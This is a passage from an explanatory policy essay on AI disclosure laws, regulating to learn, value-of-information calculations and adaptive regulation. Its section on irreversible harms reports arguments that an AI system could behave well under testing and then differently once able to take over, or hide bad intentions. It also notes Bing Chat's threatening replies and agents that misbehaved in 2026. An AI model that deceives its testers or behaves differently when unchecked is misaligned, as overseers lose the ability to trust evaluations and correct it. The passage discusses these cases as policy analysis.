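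The Code itself contains no cost estimate. Its only comment on the subject, quoted in *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, is that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates, of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system and up to €400,000 for some types of system. These are for the AI Act as a whole, which also covers uses of AI such as screening job applicants, so they are little help in estimating what a frontier developer would spend on publishing a safety framework.

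The main burden of disclosure may be staff time rather than money. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) distinguishes compliance costs from opportunity costs, meaning what a firm could have earned by using the same resources elsewhere. At a frontier developer, the people who can explain a model's dangers are often the ones who would otherwise be reducing them, so a few thousand hours of their time could be worth more than their salaries for those hours.

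O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about regulation, expect AI to take over much of this work by running tests, compiling transparency reports and watching for incidents. They suggest that some laws should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would reduce the burden on developers, but a report that a company's staff barely worked on gives outsiders less reason to believe that anyone there understands the risks.

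Differences between state laws add some expense for developers. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the example of New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A developer can meet that deadline everywhere, but conflicting definitions would be harder to manage. Enforcement also costs governments money. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature put the cost of enforcing SB 53's whistleblower protections at an "unknown but potentially significant amount".

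None of these estimates is good enough to establish a specific cost, but in all of them paperwork is a small expense for companies that spend billions on training models. It would have to be many times larger to be a strong argument against disclosure.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Publishing information can help competitors. Winter and Bullock accept that forcing companies to reveal trade secrets would harm innovation, and they want sensitive material to go to a government agency in confidence. California's SB 53 originally required developers to publish risk assessments for models they used only internally, but legislators later replaced this with confidential summaries, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

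Published test results can also help criminals. A full report on a model's biological capabilities might reveal which steps in making a weapon the model explains well, or how testers got around its safeguards. Confidential reporting keeps those details from the public, but a collection of such reports would be worth stealing. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments can handle this material securely and would rather have a federal agency collect it.

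Lawyers have raised a less obvious drawback. *More on SB 53*, a critique of a draft of the bill, warned that companies might lose attorney-client privilege over the material they summarised, which would let people suing them demand the underlying legal advice. A company that expects its frank internal assessments to be used in court has good reason to stop writing them. The critique predicted that companies would respond with "box-checking governance" instead of better safety practices.

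Redaction and confidentiality reduce these burdens, but they also reduce what outsiders can learn. In the worked example, the burden of disclosure and the accuracy of its signal were separate numbers, but in practice almost anything that makes disclosure less burdensome or safer for the developer also weakens the evidence.

### Compelled speech

LawAI notes that American disclosure laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act can also be challenged in court because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. But courts apply a more lenient standard to some commercial facts. Under the Zauderer test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, a government can require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest.

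The most important case so far concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block it in December 2025. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the company's two main claims: that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that it forces the company to speak in violation of the First.

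A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *XAI v Bonta*), applying the lenient Zauderer test (Mondaq, *When Courts Become the Regulator*). xAI appealed, and in July Swift (2026) wrote that an appeals court would soon consider whether the law demands something like the formula for Coca-Cola or an ingredient label. The Knight Institute has filed a brief supporting lenient review, arguing that laws requiring accurate information about commercial products help people make informed decisions.

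The same appeals court has ruled against a disclosure law before. In 2024 it sided with Elon Musk's company X against a California law that made social media platforms report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and misinformation. AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) welcomed the ruling, in which the judges stressed how intensely people debate those categories. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reproduces an example from the case: if courts reviewed every business disclosure requirement leniently, a state could make a social media company reveal its managers' political affiliations on the ground that some users might care.

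The disclosures SB 53 requires fall somewhere between an ingredient label and a report on hate speech. Test scores are factual, but assessing catastrophic risk requires judgement on a question that divides experts. A developer that regards such risks as science fiction could plausibly argue that California is making it take part in someone else's debate. The disagreement between optimists and pessimists is the main reason for wanting disclosure, but it also makes part of the requirement harder to defend in court.

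Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could affect the frontier AI laws in all three states, not just rules on training data. Confidential reports would ease the worry about trade secrets, but a requirement to publish has to comply with the First Amendment.

### Officials who learn more may do more

Many libertarians worry less about the cost of disclosure than about what officials will do with the information. In the worked example, overreach means false alarms in the mild world. If officials imposed strict rules whatever the evidence showed, regret in the mild world would be 10.5. The harm from overreach is therefore about equal to the cost of the strict rules, so it would be modest if they cost 10 and severe if they cost 100.

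Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians can supervise the regulators and that information alone gives officials little power, but they concede that abuse is possible and that reporting duties could become onerous. They decided against proposing broader emergency powers after watching the US Department of War punish Anthropic over a contract dispute, using powers they think Congress meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They argue that ignorance also leads to overreach, because a government that discovers a danger late will respond more clumsily.

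The reply is fairly convincing for a law like California's, under which an emergency office mostly receives reports, but less so for New York's, whose new office can write rules. Dean Ball's worry about locking in early requirements applies here. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency". An optimist who shares this concern could support a disclosure law while opposing an agency with the power to expand it.

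### No regrets compared with what?

The climate economists' disagreement about efficient and wasteful firms was really about the baseline, the situation with which they compared a policy. Whether disclosure counts as "no regrets" also depends on the baseline. Compared with having no law, a disclosure law takes some staff time and carries some legal risk. If it prevents a stronger law from passing, the public also loses the protection the stronger law would have given.

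Displacement occurs when one policy takes the place of another that a government would otherwise have adopted. SB 53 is an obvious candidate. It left out the audits and shutdown mechanism in the vetoed SB 1047 and, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, the safety procedures required before training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would also have set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $500 million on computing for a model could have been fined $50 million for a first violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

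But SB 1047 had already failed when the legislature passed SB 53, so it was a realistic baseline only if the legislature could have passed a similar bill that Governor Newsom would have signed. Illinois also counts against displacement, since it added outside audits within a year of California's law. Neither case settles the matter, because nobody can observe the laws California might have passed if SB 53 had failed.

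The worked example shows how much displacement a pessimist should tolerate. Suppose the pessimist is certain that the world is severe, and that passing a disclosure law rules out strict rules unless the evidence later calls for them. With the 80% signal, the average loss is 36.5. Without the disclosure law, the government might pass strict rules immediately, for a loss of 20, or do nothing, for a loss of 100. The pessimist should prefer disclosure unless strict rules had at least a 79% chance of passing without the law.

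That figure assumes legislators act on every warning. If they act on only half, the average loss under disclosure rises to 68.5, and the pessimist should hold out for strict rules if those rules have even a 40% chance of passing. If legislators never act, the average loss under disclosure is 0.5 higher than under light rules.

In the mild world that optimists expect, disclosure with the 80% signal costs 2.5 more than leaving the market alone, but 7.5 less than strict rules. Whether an optimist should welcome a disclosure law therefore depends on what would have happened without it. The calculation also changes if disclosure is part of a bargain, such as one in which Congress overrides state laws.

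### Disclosure as a substitute for action

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure is among the most common forms of regulation in the United States and among the least successful. Their examples include loan terms, medical consent forms and online contracts. Such a law works only if legislators require the right information, companies present it clearly, and ordinary people read, understand and use it. Most people don't read it, and many who try can't follow it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislators often choose disclosure for bad reasons: it costs the government little, meets little opposition and looks like a response to the problem.

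Some of this criticism fits AI closely. Burgher Gray, a law firm, warned in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) of "compliance theater", in which developers carefully document tests that do little to predict a catastrophe. It argued that controlled tests cannot reproduce what happens when millions of people use a model. Laws that impose little burden also tend to have weak enforcement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds no clear way to enforce AB 2013 and notes that the most likely route carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

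Unread documents are less of a problem for frontier AI than for consumer contracts. Few members of the public will study a safety framework, but academics, journalists, rival developers and government specialists will, and a few expert readers may be enough to expose a bad framework.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil support what they call targeted transparency. They argued in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice the change in those decisions and respond. For example, restaurants in Los Angeles display a hygiene grade in the window. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a poor grade without reading an inspection report, which gives its owner a reason to clean the kitchen.

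Graham, in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, applied this experience to AI in 2023 and warned that transparency "is not a quick fix". Companies may publish information that is hard to use, and political bargaining may shape a law to favour some firms. But disclosure laws can improve. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 at first left out railroads and banks and did not require standardised reports. Investors found the reports useful, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on them, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's AI law to securities regulation because the law requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge.

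The comparison with restaurants and shares has a serious weakness. Diners and investors can protect themselves by going elsewhere, but if someone uses an AI model to build a biological weapon, people who chose a different chatbot are no safer. Customers therefore have little reason to punish a developer for risks that fall mostly on strangers. Employees, investors and insurers may apply some pressure, but for catastrophic risk the most important reader of a disclosure is a government able and willing to act.

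The history Graham describes also took decades. An optimist who expects AI to spread slowly can accept that pace, but it is too slow for a pessimist who expects superhuman systems within ten years.

"Low regret" is more accurate than "no regrets", because disclosure always costs something and so cannot be the best choice in every world. But the expense is modest for very large companies, and either camp could reasonably prefer disclosure to having no law. The IPCC also mentioned a broader definition, which researchers on cutting emissions had not adopted, under which a no-regrets policy must not prevent a better one later. A disclosure law meets that condition only if legislators remain willing to strengthen or repeal it. The laws are still too new for anyone to know whether they reduce risk, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes, so even "low regret" is partly a prediction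 about how governments will use what they learn.

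## Regulating to learn and the value of information

Regulating to learn means adopting a rule mainly because it produces evidence for later decisions. Legislators can pass a disclosure law for this reason without first deciding whether AI is dangerous, as long as they expect the reports to help with a later decision, such as whether to license developers or leave them alone.

Researchers also use the broader term "regulatory learning". *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) defines it as a way for regulation to adapt to rapid advances in a technology, and The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recommends making it a continuous part of regulators' work. Under a more familiar approach, people who want a rule must show that it addresses a real harm before the government acts.

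### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep their existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford wrote that year that policies requiring a large commitment should meet a high standard of evidence.

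Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collected these statements and argued that too high a standard makes evidence harder to obtain. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Uncertainty about whether an ingredient is harmful is a reason to postpone the ban, but also a reason to require the label now.

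Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence. Most require developers to document their risk assessments, security, computing use, shutdown procedures, or incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and five partly. The United States had one, a government AI institute. The state disclosure laws have since added several more.

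The distinction is useful, but a process rule can still be hard to comply with. A testing requirement that no company could meet would amount to a ban. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most burdensome measures on the list, such as risk assessments and releasing models in stages.

Lawyers worry that companies will stop writing frank assessments if courts can obtain them, but companies already have that incentive. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can later help the other side win a lawsuit. Without a duty to document dangers, some of the evidence is never recorded, so a mandate may create records as well as reveal them, though it can't guarantee that they will be candid.

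### Doubt as a reason for delay

The evidence that reaches the public is a biased sample. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's new Bing Chat sometimes gave aggressive and threatening replies. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. They add that a good safety record can mislead when failures are rare and severe. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

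Industries facing regulation have also used calls for more evidence to delay it. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print both statements and a passage from the Lofgren letter with the topics removed, and invite readers to guess which is about AI. They end with S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped run its campaign of denial and later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

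The resemblance doesn't show that AI sceptics are wrong or dishonest. Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous because their dangers turned out to be real, and a fair comparison would include alarms that came to nothing, where asking for evidence now looks sensible. The precedents are more persuasive as examples of how companies can hold evidence the public lacks. Fossil fuel companies' own reports anticipated severe harm from climate change while the companies misled the public about it, so people waiting for public proof were partly waiting for the companies to release their evidence.

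Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including the optimist Arvind Narayanan, accepted much of this in an article in *Science* in July 2025. They acknowledged the tobacco and fossil fuel cases and warned that people have used "evidence-based policy" to justify inaction. They also listed their own ties to AI companies, which Casper and colleagues had criticised the 2024 version for omitting. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview about the article, Bommasani emphasised that policy can help produce evidence faster. The group recommended testing before release, monitoring of harms afterwards, legal protection for outside researchers, and more disclosure to both governments and the public.

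The two groups largely agree on disclosure but differ in emphasis on substantive rules. Bommasani and colleagues want such rules to follow well-established evidence, whereas Casper and colleagues consider a lack of evidence a legitimate reason to postpone them, but not always a sufficient one.

### What evidence is worth

Agreeing to gather evidence doesn't settle how much any particular report is worth. Decision theorists measure this as the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after seeing evidence instead of before:

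Value of information = (expected loss from the best choice without the evidence) − (expected loss from choosing after seeing it)

If L(a, w) is the loss from policy a in world w, and s is the evidence, the formula is:

VOI = min over a of E[L(a, w)] − E over s of { min over a of E[L(a, w) | s] }

The first term is the loss under the single best policy. For the second, the decision-maker finds the best policy for each possible piece of evidence and averages the losses, weighted by how likely each piece is. If the same policy is best whatever the evidence shows, the two terms are equal and the evidence has no value for that decision.

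In the earlier example, light rules lead to a loss of 0 in a mild world and 100 in a severe one, while strict rules lead to losses of 10 and 20. Suppose an optimist's prior (the probability held before seeing new evidence) for the severe world is 2%, and a pessimist's is 30%.

If p is the probability of the severe world, light rules have an expected loss of 100p. Strict rules have an expected loss of 10(1 − p) + 20p, or 10 + 10p. The two are equal when 90p = 10, so strict rules have the lower expected loss once p exceeds 1 in 9, about 11%. The optimist therefore chooses light rules, with an expected loss of 2 instead of 10.2. The pessimist chooses strict rules, with an expected loss of 13 instead of 30.

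Suppose a report reveals with certainty whether the world is mild or severe. The government then adopts light rules in a mild world, losing nothing, and strict rules in a severe world, losing 20. The optimist expects a loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so the report is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 to the optimist. The pessimist expects a loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6, so it is worth 13 − 6 = 7 to the pessimist.

A report that is right only 80% of the time has a very different value, because each person must first work out how far to believe it. If the report warns of danger, the optimist reasons as follows:

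- The chance that the world is severe and the report correctly warns of it is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016.
- The chance that the world is mild and the report gives a false alarm is 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196.
- The probability of a severe world after a warning, called the posterior, is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.196), or about 7.5%.

The warning nearly quadruples the optimist's estimate to 7.5%, but that is still below 11%, so light rules remain the best choice. A reassuring report would only strengthen the case for them, so the report is worth 0 to the optimist.

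The pessimist keeps strict rules after a warning but may switch to light ones after reassurance. The chance of a severe world with a falsely reassuring report is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the chance of a mild world with a correctly reassuring one is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. After reassurance, the probability of a severe world is therefore 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 9.7%, just low enough to favor light rules. Compared with strict rules, light rules are better by 10 in a mild world and worse by 80 in a severe one, so the report is worth 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 80 = 5.6 − 4.8 = 0.8.

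| Decision-maker | Probability of severe world | Best choice without evidence | Expected loss | Value of a perfect report | Value of a report right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2% | Light rules | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Undecided legislator | 10% | Light rules | 10 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Pessimist | 30% | Strict rules | 13 | 7 | 0.8 |

Once the example's 0.5 cost of disclosure is subtracted from these values, the pessimist gains 0.3 from the 80% report and the optimist loses 0.5.

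A warning must raise the optimist's probability of a severe world from 2% to 1 in 9 to change their mind. If q is the report's accuracy, this requires 0.02q ÷ [0.02q + 0.98(1 − q)] = 1/9. Rearranging gives 0.16q = 0.98(1 − q), so q is about 86%. Accuracy would have to reach about 90% for the report to cover the cost of disclosure as well.

Disclosure helps an undecided legislator most, because modest evidence in either direction can change their decision. This is the best version of the claim that disclosure improves later policy. A confident optimist might still support the law, but to persuade others rather than to learn.

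### Which mistakes matter, and which reports help

A single accuracy figure hides the fact that the optimist mainly needs few false alarms, while the pessimist mainly needs few missed dangers. If the report still catches 80% of real dangers, cutting false alarms from 20% to about 13% is enough for a warning to change the optimist's choice. If false alarms stay at 20% but the report misses more than about 23% of real dangers, a reassuring result no longer justifies light rules for the pessimist.

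Companies have more reason to hide a danger than to invent one, so pessimists should be wary of a developer's good news, and optimists should take its bad news more seriously. Sceptics such as Bender and Hanna might dismiss even the bad news as hype.

Nobody knows how accurate real disclosures are. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. Test scores may be inflated, or the tests may differ too much from ordinary use. A developer could publish every result honestly and still give legislators a poor basis for choosing between light and strict rules.

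The formula suggests judging each item in a disclosure law by which decision it might change. Benchmark scores are unlikely to change many, since both camps expect them to be high. Measuring how much automated research speeds up progress is more useful, because many pessimists would want stricter rules if the speed-up were large. *Evidence-First Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) applies similar reasoning to government analysts, who would stop refining their forecasts once more precision added little value and would focus instead on observing what a rule does.

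Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this arithmetic. They argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no record of similar events and no precise model. The probabilities of 2% and 30% are guesses, and so are the losses. The example shows what someone would have to believe for a disclosure law to be useful, but it can't show what a real law is worth.

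Narayanan and Kapoor support disclosure for a different reason. Because policymakers can't calculate the odds, they want them to prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions prove wrong. They also recommend "evidence-seeking policies", including better monitoring of AI's uses and failures. The public AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. Narayanan and Kapoor call transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk. That is too strong as a claim about learning, because an unreliable report doesn't help someone if it could never change their choice, and false reassurance can do harm.

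More evidence also can't settle disagreements about values. The GW Regulatory Studies Center proposes that agencies separate what they can estimate now, what they can learn only by watching a rule operate, and what depends on a value judgement. A government can estimate the cost of compliance and later observe whether companies follow their published frameworks. But someone still has to decide how many years of delay to medical progress would be acceptable in exchange for lowering a small risk of extinction. Two people who agreed on every probability could choose different rules because they disagreed about that tradeoff.

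### Learning from use

Companies can also release AI and watch what goes wrong. In an interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the only appropriate way to address AI's long-term risks is "to ship product and learn".

The economist Joshua Gans developed the formal case for this. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) had already found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. In that paper's model, evidence arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can discover the harms only by using AI.

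Gans imagines a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. AI brings a known benefit but may also cause damage that exceeds it. Wider use in the first period makes the planner more likely to discover any damage before the second.

An example shows why this favours speed. Suppose the benefit is 10 per period, the damage is 50 if AI proves harmful, and the planner thinks there is a 30% chance that it will. Full adoption in the first period has an expected result of 10 − (0.3 × 50) = −5, so a planner who considered only that period would refuse. But full adoption also reveals whether AI is harmful. The planner then continues if it is safe, gaining 10 in the second period, or withdraws it if it is harmful, gaining 0. This makes the second period worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the whole plan worth 2. Ignoring any discount for the future, the planner should adopt AI at once if the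 chance of harm is below 33%, compared with 20% if there were no opportunity to learn.

This result assumes that the planner can reverse adoption. If AI stays in use after it proves harmful, the second period also has an expected result of −5, and the plan's total expected loss is 10. Gans also examines this case, in which an optimistic planner adopts AI more slowly than one with no prospect of learning, while a mildly pessimistic one may still allow limited use to learn.

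Gans applies the model mainly to harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, and treats catastrophe from artificial general intelligence as a separate concern. In a later commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he accepted that the unintended consequences of new technologies are often hard to reverse. He proposed small experiments while the damage is still limited, and reforms to make AI easier to withdraw. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, exempts people who are "really worried" from the case for pressing ahead.

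Gans and Acemoglu may each be right about different harms. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and nobody should want to learn that from public use. Published test results are useful for learning about harms like this, while incident reports help with effects that no laboratory can show, such as how millions of students will change their habits once they have a chatbot.

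Incident reports matter to Gans's argument because the planner in his model sees damage as soon as it appears, while a real government often depends on a company to reveal it. Suppose the planner initially estimates a 30% chance that AI is harmful and adopts it at half scale, which gives a harmful system a 50% chance of causing visible damage in the first period. If no damage appears, the planner can lower the estimate to about 18%. If companies report only half of the damage they see, a period without reports justifies lowering it only to about 24%. Optimists who want to release AI quickly and learn from the results therefore have a good reason to support incident reporting.

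A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a limited number of users, under a regulator's supervision, before full release. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI.

Guerreiro and colleagues would let the regulator require such a trial and then use the results to approve or withdraw the product. They prefer this to taxing harmful AI because developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society, and a regulator can't observe their beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as evidence that companies will sometimes run such trials voluntarily. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposes limits that a regulator would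 loosen or tighten as it grew more or less confident about safety.

A compulsory trial would probably produce better evidence than a company's report about itself. But a regulator that can refuse wider release is running a licensing system, which many optimists oppose. A government learns less from disclosure but also commits itself to less, which is much of the reason both optimists and pessimists can accept it.

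### Harms that allow no second attempt

Pessimists accept learning from mistakes for most technologies, and many accept it for today's AI. They reject it for the worst cases because the planner in Gans's model has to survive the first period to learn from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He wrote that such risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people must anticipate the danger and pay to prevent it.

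Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI apply this to testing in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers can safely test an AI system only before it is able to kill everyone, but it has to keep behaving well afterwards, when conditions are different. They compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a trustworthy dictator by putting him in charge of a town for a while. He knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

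In the online discussion *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher challenged the comparison. He argued that developers will release many generations of AI, each somewhat more capable and independent than the last. If these systems had dangerous tendencies, some would fail visibly long before any could take over, and researchers would learn from those failures. He thought it very unlikely that the systems would hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Others replied that fixing every failure seen so far doesn't test what happens once a system can take over, and that such a system has a reason to misbehave that weaker systems lacked.

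The central question is whether failures in weaker systems predict how stronger ones will behave. The agents that misbehaved in 2026 give some support to the view that problems will emerge gradually, since people saw serious failures that fell well short of catastrophe. But the next generation's failures may be harder to see.

In the worked example, this dispute is about how accurate the report is. A pessimist with a 30% prior should ignore reassurance from any report less than about 77% accurate. For someone as worried as Yudkowsky and Soares, with a prior of 90%, the report would have to be nearly 99% accurate before good news justified light rules, and no test of a weaker model is likely to be that reliable.

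Such a pessimist can still value disclosure for its warnings, if they reach someone undecided while there is still time to act. Since the danger may begin before a model's release, the confidential reports on internal use may be the most valuable part of the state laws to these pessimists.

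## Adaptive regulation and rules built to be revised

Reports from developers can improve policy only if somebody later changes the rules because of them. Under adaptive regulation, legislators plan for this by writing rules that officials must review, and can revise, as evidence arrives. Anyone who defends a modest disclosure law as a first step relies on some version of this idea. It comes mostly from fields such as air pollution and drug safety, where governments have used it for decades.

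### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

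Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser wrote in The Regulatory Review in 2026 that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and paid too little attention to exploding pressure vessels, which were far more dangerous. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would prevent such mistakes. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose failure they could notice early and correct cheaply.

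The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had already shown in 1974 that this kind of flexibility has a value of its own. Their subject was wild land, which people can develop at any time but can't restore afterwards. Suppose a valley is worth 4 to the public this decade as wilderness, and a dam there would be worth 5. Next decade the dam would again be worth 5, while the valley will be worth either 0 or 9, with equal probability. On average, the dam is worth more in both decades, for a total of 10.

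But if people will know the valley's value by next decade, they can leave it alone for now and build the dam only if the valley turns out to be worth 0. That plan is worth 4 + (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 9) = 11. Waiting gives up 1 this decade and gains 2 from being able to choose later. Economists call this gain an option value. It exists because people can still build the dam later, but can't remove it and get the valley back.

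### Catastrophes and regulators can both be permanent

A pessimist will argue that developers should wait to release dangerous AI because nobody can reverse an extinction. But an optimist can argue that regulation also does irreversible harm. Winter and Bullock point to nuclear power, where strict rules arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean energy. Governments could have changed those rules but mostly didn't. Winter and Bullock think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented.

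A legislature can abolish a bad regulator, so the mistake is not permanent in the way extinction is. But a bad regulator that lasts fifty years does harm throughout that time, and optimists think this is much more likely than extinction. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore doesn't favour either camp until someone estimates how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

The earlier example of light and strict rules can include both. Light rules lead to a loss of 0 in a mild world and 100 in a severe one, while strict rules lead to a loss of 10 in a mild world and 20 in a severe one. Suppose conclusive evidence arrives halfway through the period. If the world is mild, strict rules adopted at the start have caused a loss of 5 by then. The loss stays at 5 if legislators repeal them and reaches 10 if they don't. A government that waits for the evidence before adopting strict rules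 loses nothing in a mild world. In a severe world, it loses 20 if it adopts them in time and 100 if the catastrophe comes first.

| Probability of a severe world | Strict rules now, never repealed | Strict rules now, repealed if the world is mild | Waiting, always in time | Waiting, always too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 30% | 13 | 9.5 | 6 | 30 |

An undecided legislator who puts the probability at 10% should never choose permanent strict rules, because waiting has a lower expected loss even if it means acting too late. If legislators will reliably repeal the rules in a mild world, that legislator should adopt them now if the chance of acting too late exceeds about 56%. For a pessimist who puts the probability at 30%, the thresholds are 29% for permanent rules and 15% for repealable ones.

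A pessimist who wants strict rules soon should try to make them easy to repeal, since repealable rules are much easier to justify to someone undecided. An optimist who believes that governments never repeal anything has a good reason to oppose rules that would otherwise be acceptable as an experiment.

### Planning to change the rules

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think governments don't have to choose between acting too early and waiting too long, because they can rewrite their regulations. They call for humility about current knowledge and for regulators who keep learning, including about how to learn better. They also admit that this is hard, because political agreement takes so much effort that institutions prefer to leave rules alone even when the evidence has changed.

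American practice also often discourages revision. In an essay on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, legal scholars complain that much of the doctrine on rulemaking still assumes an agency could get a rule right the first time if it were diligent enough.

The most useful evidence on whether governments can do better comes from *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), a survey of US federal programmes. It counts a programme as planned adaptation only if the government commits in advance to re-examining the policy from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-examination.

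McCray and colleagues found 32 initiatives that looked promising, and only five passed. More than half failed because the researchers couldn't confirm that the review had happened or it dealt only with minor matters such as paperwork. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In a few other cases, agencies changed or dropped rules without studying their effects, which the researchers call "changing without learning". In several more, agencies studied the effects carefully but left the rules unchanged.

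### Air pollution and road safety

The most developed of the five programmes covers air pollution. In 1977 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air quality standards every five years. Legislators added this requirement at the last minute while reconciling two versions of a bill. For each pollutant, EPA scientists summarise the research on its health effects, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a different standard to the head of the agency.

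These reviews changed the rules on particulate matter, the soot and dust people breathe in. Officials at first measured all suspended particles because they worried about visible black smoke. Later studies found that smaller particles were more strongly associated with illness. The EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across in 1987 and added a limit for those under 2.5 micrometres in 1997. Congress also gave the agency more research money than it had requested, and the National Academies helped plan a ten-year research programme on the questions regulators would have to answer in the next reviews.

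McCray and colleagues cite estimates that Clean Air Act rules account for about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all US regulation, and that reducing particulates accounts for 90% of that share. If so, about two-thirds of the total comes from controlling this one pollutant, under standards that are subject to regular review. The reviews were often late, and several began only after lawsuits and court orders. But they changed many of the standards, relaxing some and tightening others.

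The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also had an active review programme. Its analysts measured what old safety rules had achieved and published a series of reports. The staff whom McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used the reports to adjust a rule.

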